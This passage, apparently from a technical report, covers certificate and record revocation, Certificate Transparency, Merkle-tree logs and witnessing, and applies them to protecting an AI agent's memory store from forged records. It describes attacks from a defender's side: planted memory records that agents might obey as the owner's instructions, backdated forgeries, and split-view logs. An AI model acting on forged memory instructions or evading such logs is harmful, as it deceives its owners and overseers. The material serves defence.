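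The exception depended on the certificate's age, so a new driver signed with an old certificate could qualify. In July 2023 Cisco Talos, a security research group, reported that attackers had used this loophole to deploy thousands of malicious drivers. More than a dozen old certificates were available on GitHub, along with their private keys and passwords. Free tools intercepted the signing program's request for the current time and supplied a date when the certificate was still valid. One tool also replaced the trusted timestamp with one from a fake authority. In an example from Talos, Windows displayed a warning in the details of such a signature but still ran the driver.

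Microsoft blocked the certificates that Talos named but kept the exception. It had ended the old signing programme in 2021, and all the certificates had since expired, but Windows still trusted drivers signed with them. In *Advancing Windows driver security*, Waxman (2026) announced that the April 2026 update would end this default trust on recent versions of Windows 11 and Windows Server. Windows still accepts a list of reputable old drivers, which Microsoft compiled using two years of data on which drivers computers load.

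Each Windows computer first logs the drivers it would block but lets them run. According to *The Windows Driver Policy* from Microsoft, an ordinary PC starts blocking after 250 hours of use and three restarts without any such driver. If one loads, the count returns to zero, so a computer that regularly uses an old driver will never start blocking, even if that driver is malicious.

### ApertoMemory's version 1

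Ferro's ApertoMemory format already has an old version to retire. Ferro (2026), in *ApertoMemory*, specified version 1 in July 2026, and a revision dated 22 July forbids anyone to create new records in it. Version 1 had three flaws:

- Nothing tied the signature to the author named in the record. An attacker could sign with their own key, name the store's owner as author and pass the check.
- The signature did not cover the record's identifier, its section of the store or its format version, so whoever ran the storage server could change them.
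- When a check failed, the software still returned the text, with a warning that the calling program could ignore.

In version 2, the author field must match a hash of the key that verified the signature. The signature covers the other three fields, so an attacker can't relabel a version 2 record as version 1 to avoid the stricter checks. Software withholds any record that fails these checks.

### Migrate, attribute or refuse

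Converting a record to version 2 means signing it again, so the new signature shows who converted the record and not who wrote it. The migration software therefore has to check the old signature against the keys the owner accepts, whatever the author field contains. Ferro allows three outcomes:

| Outcome | Which key verifies the old signature | What the software does | How readers treat the record |
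|---|---|---|---|
| Migrate | The owner's own | Signs it again as the owner's | As the owner's own |
| Attribute | Another key the owner accepts | Signs it with a note naming the proven author | As trusted, but never as the owner's own |
| Refuse | None that the owner accepts | Leaves it as it is and reports it | As unverified, and only on request |

The owner can also quarantine a refused record. The software then converts it and adds a note that its author is unproven, and readers still treat it as unverified.

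These rules prevent what Ferro calls provenance laundering. Suppose an attacker has planted a version 1 record that names the owner as its author. Migration software that signs everything in the store with the owner's key would sign this record too. A careful reader could have rejected the forgery before the upgrade, but afterwards it would have the owner's genuine signature, and an agent might follow its text as the owner's instructions. An unreleased version of Ferro's own migration code had this flaw, but a review caught it.

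The migration check has a gap too. The software cannot detect whether someone moved a genuine record before the upgrade, because version 1 signatures did not cover a record's place in the store.

### Migrating 1,000 old records

Suppose the company has 1,000 version 1 records from a pilot project. The migration software checks their signatures, with these results:

| Who signed the record | Records | Outcome |
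|---|---|---|
| The company, with its own key | 620 | Migrate |
| A current agent | 270 | Attribute |
| A former contractor whose key the company no longer accepts | 80 | Refuse |
| Apparently a test agent, but nobody kept its public key | 25 | Refuse |
| Unknown, although the record names the company as author | 5 | Refuse |

Agents can use 890 records immediately. The 270 attributed records still depend on their authors' keys, so removing a stolen key from the keyrings would affect them too.

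The last five records are probably forgeries. Ferro's unreleased code would have signed all 1,000 records as the company's own, and nobody could then have picked out the five by their signatures. The company should keep the original store, readable only by investigators, until it has checked the migration.

It could rescue the contractor's 80 records by accepting the contractor's key again. But agents would then also accept anything the contractor signs in future, unless their software can apply a cut-off date to the key.

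In a store that has never used signatures, the software would have to refuse every record. The company's access logs may show which agent wrote each one, but anyone who could edit the logs could have changed the agent's name. The company can still keep that name as a claimed author.

### The remaining 110 records

The company can delete the refused records, quarantine them until someone reviews them, or let agents read them with an "unverified" label. The costs below are based on the earlier assumptions of $1 to recheck a record and an average loss of $5,000 from a forgery that stays in use. They are also based on the assumption that the other 105 records are genuine.

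| Choice | Cost |
|---|---|
| Delete | The 105 genuine records, about a day's work for the research agent if their sources still exist, and the evidence about the five forgeries |
| Quarantine | $110 for the review, and a delay before agents can use the genuine records |
| Keep as unverified | Up to $25,000 if agents ignore the label on the forgeries |

Quarantine is the best choice here because a review costs so little. Reviewing a million unsigned records would cost $1,000,000. The company might then let agents use unchecked records for internal summaries, but require a check before any record supports a payment.

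A record can be hard to delete if copies survive in backups. ApertoMemory encrypts each record with a separate key, so the company can make the stored copies unreadable by destroying that key. Destroying the key does not affect text that an agent has already copied into a summary.

### End dates and counts

If the company lets agents keep reading some old records, it has made an exception like Worldpay's and should list the exact records covered. On the day of the migration, it can save a SHA-256 hash of each of the 110 records, about 3.5 kB in all, and have its software reject any other version 1 record. The software would then reject a new record that an attacker wrote in the old format and backdated, the kind of forgery that defeated the Windows exception.

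The exception also needs an end date, or nobody has a reason to finish the work. Markham (2016), in *SHA-1 exception request*, noted with dismay that Visa had told manufacturers when to stop selling terminals that didn't support SHA-1's replacement, but had not told shops when to stop using them. The Windows exception had no end date either and lasted nearly ten years. If the company grants an extension, it should expect the next team to ask for the same, as First Data did after TSYS.

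Counting how often agents read the old records, and for which tasks, shows what would stop working on the end date. Mozilla had to reverse its first SHA-1 ban because it had not known who would lose access. The software should report the number of old records it withholds separately from the number of new ones it withholds for failing authentication, because one newly tampered record would be easy to miss among 110 expected refusals.

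A count is not enough to retire the old format if every use extends the exception, as it does on Windows. The company could stop reading version 1 records after a month without any agent needing one, or on 30 June at the latest. Any records that nobody has reviewed by then should go into an archive that agents cannot search.

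## Keeping a log that outsiders can check

To revoke, review or migrate bad records, the company needs a complete list of what its agents have signed. In 2011 the Dutch CA DigiNotar had no complete list of the certificates it had signed.

### DigiNotar's unknown certificates

In July of that year, an intruder used DigiNotar's systems to issue certificates for other people's websites. DigiNotar noticed the break-in on 19 July and revoked the forged certificates it could find, but it missed one that covered Google's sites. Attackers used that certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them in Iran. The certificate came to light in late August, seven weeks after the intruder issued it, when a Gmail user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome. Chrome showed the warning because DigiNotar was not on its built-in list of the CAs that Google used.

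Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted 531 forged certificates. There may have been more, because the intruder had tampered with the logs on DigiNotar's servers. DigiNotar's OCSP server returned "good" for any serial number that had not been revoked, including those of forgeries nobody had found. DigiNotar later changed the server to return "good" only for certificates it knew it had issued. By then browser makers were removing DigiNotar as a trusted CA, because nobody could tell which certificates to revoke.

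The company's agents have the same weakness, because they treat any record not on the revocation list as current. If a thief signs a record with a stolen key and nobody notices the record, it will never be on the list.

### Certificate Transparency

Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google published a remedy in 2013. Certificate Transparency (CT) puts certificates in public logs, which operators can add to but not edit:

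1. The CA prepares a certificate and submits a draft of it to several logs.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it, with the current time.
3. The CA includes these promises in the finished certificate.
4. The operator adds the entry to the log within a maximum delay, traditionally 24 hours.
5. The browser checks the signatures on the promises and refuses a certificate that doesn't have enough of them.
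6. Anyone can download the log and look for certificates issued for their own domains.

Chrome and Safari have required this of new certificates since 2018, and Firefox since 2025.

The browser normally checks only the promise, not the log. A dishonest log operator could sign a promise and never add the certificate, which is one reason browsers usually require promises from at least two logs.

With CT, the intruder could still have issued a certificate for Google, but Google could have found it in a log within about a day. Browsers would have refused the certificate if the intruder had kept it out of the logs. Someone would still have had to revoke it, because a bad certificate stays valid after it is logged. CT also depends on domain owners watching the logs, which many don't do.

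### Eight records in a Merkle tree

A log is useful to outsiders only if they can check that the operator has not changed it. A Merkle tree lets them do this with a few hashes, instead of downloading the whole log and comparing it with an earlier copy.

Suppose the company's log contains eight records, numbered 0 to 7, and record A is number 5. The software hashes each record to get h₀ to h₇. It then hashes those values in pairs and repeats this until one value remains. In the table, H is the hash function and h₀₃ is the hash that covers records 0 to 3.

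| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Top | R₈ = H(h₀₃, h₄₇) |
| Third | h₀₃ = H(h₀₁, h₂₃) and h₄₇ = H(h₄₅, h₆₇) |
| Second | h₀₁ = H(h₀, h₁), h₂₃ = H(h₂, h₃), h₄₅ = H(h₄, h₅) and h₆₇ = H(h₆, h₇) |
| Bottom | h₀, h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄, h₅, h₆ and h₇ |

The software puts a byte of value 0 in front of each record before hashing it, and a byte of value 1 in front of each pair of hashes, so that nobody can pass off a pair as a record. The operator regularly signs a checkpoint, which contains the top hash and the number of records. Signing it commits the operator to every record in the tree.

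An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the tree. For record A, it consists of h₄, h₆₇ and h₀₃. A reader who has A and the checkpoint does the following:

1. Hash A to get h₅.
2. Compute H(h₄, h₅), which is h₄₅.
3. Compute H(h₄₅, h₆₇), which is h₄₇.
4. Compute H(h₀₃, h₄₇) and compare the result with R₈.

The record's number determines the order of the hashes within each pair. In binary, 5 is 101, and its digits, read from right to left, give the order at each step. A 1 puts the proof's hash on the left, and a 0 puts it on the right. The proof therefore also confirms A's position in the log. If someone had changed the account number in A, h₅ would be different and the last step would not give R₈.

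Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. The company's 1,000,000 records fit in a tree with 20 levels of pairing, since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. A proof takes up to 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes, whereas a list of every record's hash would take 32 MB. A billion records would need 30 hashes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose an auditor saved the top hash when the log had six records, which was

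R₆ = H(h₀₃, h₄₅)

The log now has eight records, and the operator sends the auditor h₀₃, h₄₅ and h₆₇. The auditor checks that

H(h₀₃, h₄₅) = R₆ and H(h₀₃, H(h₄₅, h₆₇)) = R₈

If both equations hold, the first six records are the same in both trees. If the operator had replaced record A after the auditor's first visit, h₄₅ would have changed. The old value would satisfy only the first equation, and the new value only the second.

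### Split views

The operator can defeat both proofs with a split view, which means keeping two trees from the start and showing them to different people. Suppose an employee who helped with the fraud also runs the log. Number 5 is record A in one tree and a harmless note in the other. The employee shows the first tree to the payment agent and the second to the auditor. Each receives valid proofs and a genuine signature, so neither can tell that the other is seeing something different.

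The two top hashes differ, so comparing them exposes the fraud. Independent witnesses can do this routinely. *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft standard that applies CT to agents' histories and memories, gives the procedure. At regular intervals, a witness:

1. fetches the latest checkpoint and verifies the operator's signature
2. checks a consistency proof from the last checkpoint it saw to this one
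3. signs the new checkpoint and publishes its signature somewhere the operator cannot write.

An honest, working witness never signs two conflicting histories, so readers who require enough witness signatures will all see the same log. If *k* of *n* witnesses must sign, an operator needs at least 2*k* − *n* dishonest or faulty witnesses to get two conflicting views accepted.

| Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses needed for a split view | Witnesses that can be offline |
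|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | None | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 of 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 |

Under the first rule, the operator can show two witnesses different views of the log, and both views will pass. Even this weak rule leaves evidence in the witnesses' checkpoints. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) advises anyone monitoring a log to compare the checkpoints of every witness that readers might rely on.

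A witness's first signature on a log proves little, because the witness has no earlier checkpoint to compare with. *The Agent Record* therefore tells readers not to count it. Otherwise, an operator could rewrite its log, rename it, and have a witness sign it as a new log. Readers must treat a witness's refusal to sign as evidence against the checkpoint.

Witnessing uses little bandwidth. With a checkpoint every five minutes, the interval used in *The Agent Record*, the company would send each witness 288 consistency proofs a day, totalling less than 200 kB. The company could ask its auditor, its bank and the credit agency that supplies it with records to act as witnesses. Its cloud provider would be a poor choice if that provider also hosts the log, because one intruder might then control both the log and the witness.

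### Logging as part of issuing

In Certificate Transparency, the certificate authority signs a certificate and other organisations log it. Merkle Tree Certificates combine the two steps. Engineers from Google, Apple and Cloudflare are helping to standardise them.

The main reason is the size of signatures that can withstand quantum computers. One common type, ML-DSA-44, takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the smallest signatures in use today. With the CA's signature and two logs' promises, each new connection would have to carry 7,260 bytes of signatures. Benjamin and colleagues reduce this by having the CA sign many certificates at once:

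1. The CA confirms that the applicant controls the domain, then adds an entry to its own log.
2. It signs a checkpoint, which certifies every entry in the log.
3. Outside organisations check that the log has only grown, and sign the checkpoint too. Those that act as mirrors also keep a full copy of the log.
4. The CA builds the certificate from the entry, an inclusion proof and these signatures.

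Browsers can also download recent top hashes in advance. A website can then send those browsers a certificate with an inclusion proof and no signatures. Let's Encrypt puts the proof at 736 bytes, the size of 23 hashes, according to *Let's Encrypt規畫2027年建立後量子憑證架構*, a news report by Taiwan's iThome.

Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) points out that a CA cannot issue such a certificate without putting it in a public tree. This removes the weakness of the signed promise. An intruder like the one at DigiNotar could still add a false entry but could not hide it.

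Google has set out a timetable for Chrome:

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Under way since early 2026 | A trial with Cloudflare, in which an ordinary certificate backs up every new one |
| First quarter of 2027 | Established operators of CT logs help to launch the first public Merkle Tree Certificates |
| Third quarter of 2027 | Chrome opens the programme to other CAs |

Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announced a new CA that will issue Merkle Tree Certificates at scale. Let's Encrypt plans to be ready for production use in 2027. Its work has more than €1 million in funding from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency (Let's Encrypt, 2026).

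Browser makers differ on how many signatures to require. Clements (2026) explains in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* that Chrome will require at least two on a certificate that carries signatures, one from the CA and one from a mirror. A dishonest CA could therefore show different logs to two mirrors and get certificates from both logs accepted, although anyone comparing the mirrors would notice. Apple has adopted a rule requiring three, according to Ivezic (2026) in *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI*.

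### Revoking by position in the log

In a Merkle Tree Certificate, the serial number consists of the log's number and the entry's position in that log. Benjamin and colleagues use this to let browsers revoke a range of positions, even if nobody knows what the entries contain. For example, if a CA refuses to reveal entries 5,000 to 5,010, browsers can reject only those eleven. They can also reject everything after a certain position while still accepting the CA's older certificates.

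Ordinary revocation lists and OCSP work as before for single certificates. These details come from the July 2026 draft of the standard, which is not final. The IETF working group's page, *PKI, Logs, And Tree Signatures (plants)*, lists a newer version dated 1 November.

Revocation by position would suit the research agent's stolen key. Suppose each agent has its own log, numbered from 0, and readers accept only logged records. The 28,000 records from before 1 March are at positions 0 to 27,999. With one short entry, the company can revoke everything the old key signed from position 28,000 onwards. That covers the 2,000 later genuine records and every forgery, including backdated ones.

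If all forty agents shared one log, the same range would also include the other agents' records since 1 March, so the revocation would have to specify the research agent's key as well as the position.

The company has to keep each record's hash in its log for as long as anyone might rely on the record. The web's logs can discard old entries, and in its tests Chrome expects entries to stay available for only 14 days after a certificate expires. Storage is not a problem for the company, because a million hashes and the tree above them take about 64 MB.

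### What the company's agents would check

The company can apply the same idea by logging every record as part of writing it. When an agent reads a record, the store would send an inclusion proof and a checkpoint signed by two of the three witnesses. The agent's software would refuse the record if the proof failed. A thief with the research agent's key would then have to log a forged record before other agents would accept it, and the company could find it in the log.

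Agents could read a new record only after the next checkpoint, which could be five minutes away or slightly more. That would rarely matter to the bookkeeping agent. If two agents need to pass work to each other faster, the log could issue a signed receipt at once, and the second agent could accept the receipt for the next ten minutes. This brings back CT's weakness, because a dishonest operator might issue a receipt and never log the record. The first agent should keep the receipt, because it would prove the operator's failure if the record never appeared in the log.

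### MemLineage's log

Ouyang and Hou's MemLineage already has part of this design. For each record, it adds to a Merkle log the value

H(identifier ‖ signature)

and when an agent retrieves the record, the software checks an inclusion proof against the latest top hash. Records that fail the check do not reach the model. To delete a record, the host, meaning the program that runs the agent, adds a tombstone. This is a new log entry that gives the deleted record's identifier and the reason. The original entry stays in the log, so nobody can delete a record without leaving a trace.

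The host also runs the log. Ouyang and Hou assume that the host is honest and expect it to keep the log's starting hash confidential. CT publishes its checkpoints so that outsiders can compare them. An intruder who controlled MemLineage's host could keep two logs, and no outsider would notice. The design protects the company against an attacker who can edit only the store, but it doesn't protect an auditor against the company. The company could fix this without changing any records by sending its checkpoints to outside witnesses.

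In any append-only log, a deleted record's inclusion proof still succeeds after a tombstone is added, because the original entry is still in the tree. Suppose the company deletes record A, and someone later restores a backup that contains it. A's signature and inclusion proof are both valid. An inclusion proof can only show that an entry is in the log, so A's proof can't rule out a tombstone. To find out whether one exists, the reader would have to search the whole log or check the company's signed revocation list. The company therefore still needs that list, just as browsers still need revocation alongside CT.

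### SCITT

Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT) is a general design from the Internet Engineering Task Force for logs that outsiders can check. The logs can hold signed statements of any kind, such as a list of the components in a program. The issuer signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service, which adds it to an append-only log and returns a signed receipt. The receipt contains an inclusion proof, so a reader who already has the service's public key can check offline that the statement was logged.

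Several drafts apply SCITT to AI agents. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) defines a capsule as a record of one action by an agent. Agents produce a capsule even when software blocks the action, because a log of only successful actions could not show that the safeguards ever worked. The transparency service receives only the capsule's hash.

Mih ranks records by how well their history is protected. The last column of this table shows what a dishonest agent, or a thief who has stolen its key, could still do.

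| Rank | What the record comes with | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone | No link to other records | Anyone with the key can add, replace or leave out records |
| Chained | The hash of the record before it | Anyone with the key can rewrite the whole chain, or cut off its end |
| Anchored | Proof that an independent log contains the chain's top hash | Anyone with the key can still change whatever came after the last anchoring |

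Changing one record in a chain breaks the link after it, but someone with the key can recompute all the later links. Removing records from the end is even easier. If the research agent's chain has 30,000 records and someone removes the last 500, the first 29,500 still form a valid chain. In *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts*, Toraman (2026) gives both this problem and protection against split views as reasons to register chained records with a transparency service.

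The producer of a capsule states its rank, and the reader has to work out the rank independently and report any exaggeration. However, a capsule counts as "chained" if its own link is well formed, even if the reader cannot find the earlier record it refers to. Mih allows this so that a capsule's rank does not depend on which other records the reader holds. A missing earlier record produces a separate report, which the payment agent should consider along with the rank.

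*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) applies the same ranks to memory. A capsule for a payment can include a hash of the memory the agent relied on. The payment's rank and the memory's rank are independent, so an anchored payment may rely on a memory that is only chained. Rampalli also warns that these records cannot show whether the software was honest when it wrote them.

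When the company starts its log, it will have a million existing records to add. The log can prove only that they existed on the day the company added them. Mih's draft has a "backfilled" mode for this case, which keeps the import date separate from the date given in the old record.

A receipt can also remain in use after its signature method stops being secure. Mih's solution is to register the old receipt again under a newer method before anyone breaks the old one. This problem will almost certainly affect a memory record that agents still use in twenty years, though it seldom affects certificates that last 47 days.

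### Whose keys the checker uses

*The Agent Record* describes a working registry that keeps a separate log for each of more than 600 agents and signs a checkpoint every five minutes. Each agent records a "seal", the SHA-256 hash of its memory, and checks its memory against the seal at the start of the next session. The registry does not store the memory itself. A mismatch shows that something has changed, but if one seal covers the whole store, it does not show which record changed. The company would do better to log each record separately.

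An agent can also export its history with all the proofs. Anyone who checks the export gets one of four results:

| Result | What the checker has established |
|---|---|
| Witnessed | The proofs are valid, and an independent witness whose key the checker already had has followed the log over time |
| Consistent but unwitnessed | The proofs are valid under the registry's key, which the checker already had, but there could be a split view |
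| Unanchored | The proofs are valid, but every key came from the export itself |
| Diverged | A proof failed, a key was wrong, a witness refused to sign, or two checkpoints conflict |

If an auditor checks an exported log using only the public keys in the file, the whole log could be a forgery. An attacker can generate new keys, invent a history, sign it and include the public keys, and all the signatures will be valid. The company's auditor should therefore get the log's public key from the company in person or from a contract, and the witnesses' keys from the witnesses.

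The registry's own checking program made this mistake. Two outside reviewers each found a case within a day, and the developers then found another. They also found that the program mishandled very large numbers. A dishonest operator could claim that a log had 4,294,967,297 entries, one more than 2³², and then forge inclusion and consistency proofs. The developers have fixed these faults, but as of August 2026 nobody outside the project had built a second checking program from the draft. The company should test its own software with invalid proofs as well as valid ones.

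### Keeping log entries confidential

Certificates are public, so CT can publish them in full. Memory records may contain bank details, medical information or merger plans, so the usual approach is to log only a hash of each record.

A hash does not hide content that outsiders can guess, which is why the company's revocation list uses random identifiers. Suppose a record consists of a supplier's name and an eight-digit account number. There are 100 million possible numbers. A computer that hashes ten million short texts a second can try them all in ten seconds and see which one matches the log. Rampalli mentions this risk and recommends a salt, which is a random value that the software hashes together with the record:

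H(salt ‖ record)

With a 16-byte salt, an attacker would have to try 2¹²⁸ values for every guess at the text. The company stores the salt with the record and gives it only to people allowed to see the record.

MemLineage gets a similar effect without a salt. Its log entry is a hash of data that includes the record's signature, and nobody can work out the signature from a guess at the text. This protection lasts as long as the signature stays private.

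The log can also reveal when agents were active. An outsider who sees 300 new entries on a Sunday night can infer that something unusual is probably happening, even if every entry is a salted hash. For a similar reason, Ferro forbids record identifiers that contain the creation time, whereas MemLineage uses them. The company doesn't have to publish individual entries, because witnesses need only the checkpoints and consistency proofs. These reveal the number of new records but not when agents wrote each one. However, if the company withholds the entries, outsiders can't keep a mirror, which would still hold a copy if the company later refused to produce an entry.

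Confidential entries also limit what outsiders can find. Google can search CT logs for certificates it did not request. An outsider who has only the company's hashes can confirm that nobody has rewritten the log and check any record the company discloses. But the outsider can't search for forged account numbers, so the company has to do that itself.

### Erasing a record from a permanent log

Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, lets people in many cases require an organisation to delete their personal data. Suppose a supplier's former employee asks the company to erase record 5 in the tree of eight, which includes her home address.

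The company can delete the record and keep h₅. Every other record's inclusion proof still works, because the proofs use only hashes. How much remains of the address depends on what the company logged:

| What the company logged | What remains after it deletes its own copy |
|---|---|
| The full record | The address |
| An encrypted copy | Text that nobody can read, unless someone kept the key or breaks the encryption |
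| A plain hash | A value that can still confirm a guess at the address |
| A salted hash | A random-looking value, if the company also deletes the salt |

A salted hash is the best choice. European regulators have long held that a hash can still be personal data if someone can link it to a person, so deleting the salt matters as much as deleting the record. The company should also keep the reason in the tombstone general, such as "erased on request", because a reason like "home address of Anna Visser, erased on request" would make part of the deleted information permanent.

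The company can make copies in backups unreadable by destroying the record's encryption key, as with ApertoMemory. SAIHM (2026), a draft memory protocol, combines this kind of encryption with a public blockchain log and calls the result a "cryptographic right-to-erasure".

Destroying a key works only if nobody can recreate it. SAIHM derives its keys from the user's wallet, the program that holds the user's main key. If software can calculate a record's key from the main key alone, anyone with the main key can recreate the record's key after it is deleted. The company should generate each record's key at random and keep the keys out of its long-term backups, because restoring a backup would also restore any deleted keys it contained.

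The company also has to remove the address from any summaries that agents wrote from the record.

Erasure also destroys evidence. Once record 5 and its salt are gone, the company can show that the research agent wrote something at that position, but not what it wrote. The company wants to stop the agents using record A immediately, but it should keep the record as evidence, encrypted and out of their reach, until the fraud investigation is over.

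## Watching the log and getting revocations done

A log helps only if someone reads it and someone with enough power gets the bad certificates revoked. On the web, both steps have often failed.

### Symantec's test certificates

In September 2015 Google learned of an entry in the CT logs for a google.com certificate that it had never requested. According to SecurityWeek, the certificate came from Thawte, a CA owned by Symantec, and Symantec said its staff had made it for testing. Symantec's first review found 23 such certificates, covering five organisations. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several more after a few minutes' work in the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 2,622, most of them for unregistered domains, which meant its first review had found fewer than 1% of the total.

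Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every new certificate from 1 June 2016. TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs* reports that even after this, Andrew Ayer, founder of the monitoring company SSLMate, found 108 more bad certificates through the logs.

Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* lists many other failures, some of them revealed by audits or Symantec's own reports. Browser makers eventually agreed to withdraw their trust in stages. In May 2018, Firefox was scheduled to start rejecting Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, which predated Google's logging rule. Most of the rest were to follow in October 2018. That final date came three years after the google.com discovery, partly because thousands of legitimate websites needed time to change CAs.

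### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a public service at 1.1.1.1 that looks up domain names for millions of devices. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina CA in Croatia issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its own systems. The certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them for eighteen months.

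Cloudflare operates CT logs and also a monitor that warns its customers about unexpected certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) says "We failed three times" and gives these reasons:

- The monitor did not send alerts about certificates for IP addresses.
- Cloudflare has so many certificates of its own that its staff could not review all the alerts, and it had not built good enough filters.
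- Because the alerts were so noisy, it had not turned them on for all its domains.

Outsiders found the certificates first, and one posted about them on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare received reports through its programme for reporting security flaws on 2 and 3 September, and misjudged both. The right team learned of the problem only from a message to a public mailing list, 30 hours after the first report. *Incident Report* (Youfu Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates that were still valid that day. Fina had already revoked the other nine, one of them within a minute.

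The response was fairly quick once Cloudflare notified Fina and Microsoft at 12:16 on 3 September. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina by default, was blocking the certificates by 21:27. Fina revoked the last three the next morning, 18 hours after the notice. Chrome, Firefox, Apple and Android had never trusted Fina by default, and Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates.

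Within a day of starting to look at Fina's other certificates, people found one for 2.2.2.2, an address assigned to Oracle, and several for invalid names. Cloudflare was also lucky that Fina had logged its mistakes. Most software that looks up domain names doesn't require certificates to be logged, so an attacker could have kept such a certificate out of the logs.

### How much the monitors miss

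*Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) estimated that even the smallest useful set of logs grew by 28 GB a day in 2018. Most domain owners therefore rely on a monitor, a service that downloads the logs and lets people search them by domain.

Li and colleagues searched five monitors for certificates of the 1,000 most popular websites. Nobody has a complete list of these certificates, so they compared each monitor's results with the combined results of all five. Several of the same researchers repeated the test with six monitors and about 4,000 domains over 52 days in early 2020 (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024, *Certificate Transparency Revisited*). The table shows the share of certificates each monitor failed to return.

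| Monitor | Missing in October 2018 | Missing at least once in early 2020 | Missing throughout early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 12.6% | 21.4% | 0.3% |
| crt.sh | 14.4% | 8.4% | 0% |
| Facebook | 34.0% | 65.7% | 39.9% |
| SSLMate | 47.1% | 32.2% | 0% |
| Google | 52.3% | 9.9% | 2.1% |
| Entrust | Not tested | 64.5% | 53.7% |

Ayer disputed a later version of the 2019 study in *Reliability of Monitors*, a discussion that Kimura (2023) started. Ayer wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of SSLMate's longer answers and had matched certificates incorrectly. They could not name one certificate acceptable to browsers that SSLMate had actually missed. Ayer has a commercial interest in SSLMate, but the 2020 results support Ayer on this point, since SSLMate returned every certificate at least once. Most of its failures then were error messages, so users could at least see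 that the answer was incomplete.

The objections do not account for the problems at other monitors. Censys told Li and colleagues that it might have lost records while moving its data. The monitors missed a much smaller share of certificates for less popular websites. For sites ranked between 500,000 and 1,000,000, the best monitor missed 0.2% and the worst missed 6.7%.

Many of the certificates missing in 2020 appeared later. Nearly all of these appeared within two days at SSLMate and 15 days at Censys, but Entrust took up to 51 days. Entrust's search was also case-sensitive, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate by requesting it for "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

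Sun and colleagues propose "watchers", programs that regularly compare the answers of several monitors. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) describes a version of CT with receipts. If a monitor hired by a domain owner raised no alarm, this version would let the owner test whether the monitor had failed to react.

### Replaced but not revoked after Heartbleed

Finding a dangerous certificate is sometimes easier than getting it revoked. When the Heartbleed flaw became public on 7 April 2014, owners of affected websites had good reason to assume that someone had copied their private keys, and needed to replace and revoke their certificates.

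In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues tracked 107,712 vulnerable certificates from the million most popular websites. After three weeks, the owners had replaced 26.7% of them and revoked fewer than 13%. When owners replaced a certificate because of Heartbleed, they left the old one unrevoked in 60% of cases, so anyone who had stolen its key could still use it. In 4.1% of cases, the new certificate used the same exposed key. Some of the unrevoked certificates would not expire until 2020.

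The number of revocations dropped every weekend, which suggests that people slowed the process. The CAs' publishing schedules were not the cause, because 95% of the revocation lists were less than a day old. Dumitraș (2014), one of the researchers, thought many administrators did not understand the danger of getting a new certificate without revoking the old one. The company could make the same mistake by giving its research agent a new key on 20 March and leaving the stolen one in the keyrings.

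### Let's Encrypt's million exceptions

In 2014 the decision to revoke was mostly up to website owners. In two later cases the CA itself had made the mistake, and the rules required it to revoke.

On 29 February 2020, Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it checked CAA records, in which a domain's owner states which CAs may issue certificates for it. Let's Encrypt (2020) counted 3,048,289 affected certificates, and it had until 5 March to revoke them. Let's Encrypt's *2020.02.29 CAA Rechecking Bug* (2020) describes what it did instead:

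| Certificates | Number | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| CAA record forbade Let's Encrypt to issue when it found the bug | 445 | Revoke first |
| Owner had already replaced the certificate | 1,706,505 | Revoke by the deadline |
| The rest | More than 1 million | Leave until revocation would not be needlessly disruptive |

Let's Encrypt argued that revoking the last group would break too many websites, and that the certificates would expire within 90 days anyway. Korzhitskii checked the listed certificates that expired over the following month and found that 297,000 of them had never been revoked.

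This order was sensible because it dealt first with the most likely danger and then with the certificates that nobody would miss. But it also let the CA that had broken the rules decide how fully to follow them.

### DigiCert and the court order

A missing underscore caused DigiCert's mass revocation in 2024. A customer can prove control of a domain by publishing a random value from the CA in the domain's DNS records, and DigiCert had failed to put the required underscore in front of some of these values. The error was unlikely to help an attacker, but the rules required DigiCert to revoke the certificates within 24 hours. The error affected 83,267 certificates belonging to 6,807 customers, according to SANS, a security training organisation. The timeline comes from DigiCert's own incident report (Rowley, 2024).

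| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 July, 02:17 | DigiCert reports the error publicly |
| 29 July, 22:36 | It has a list of affected certificates and notifies customers |
| 30 July, 11:33 | It learns that a customer has asked a court to block the revocation |
| 30 July, 19:01 | The court issues a temporary restraining order |
| 30 July, 19:52 | DigiCert gives all customers until 3 August |
| 3 August, 19:30 | DigiCert completes the revocation of website certificates |

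The customer was Alegeus, a healthcare payments company. According to Censys' *The DigiCert DCV Bug* (2024), Alegeus feared that its clients would lose access. DigiCert's terms already allowed it to revoke without notice, but the court still issued the order.

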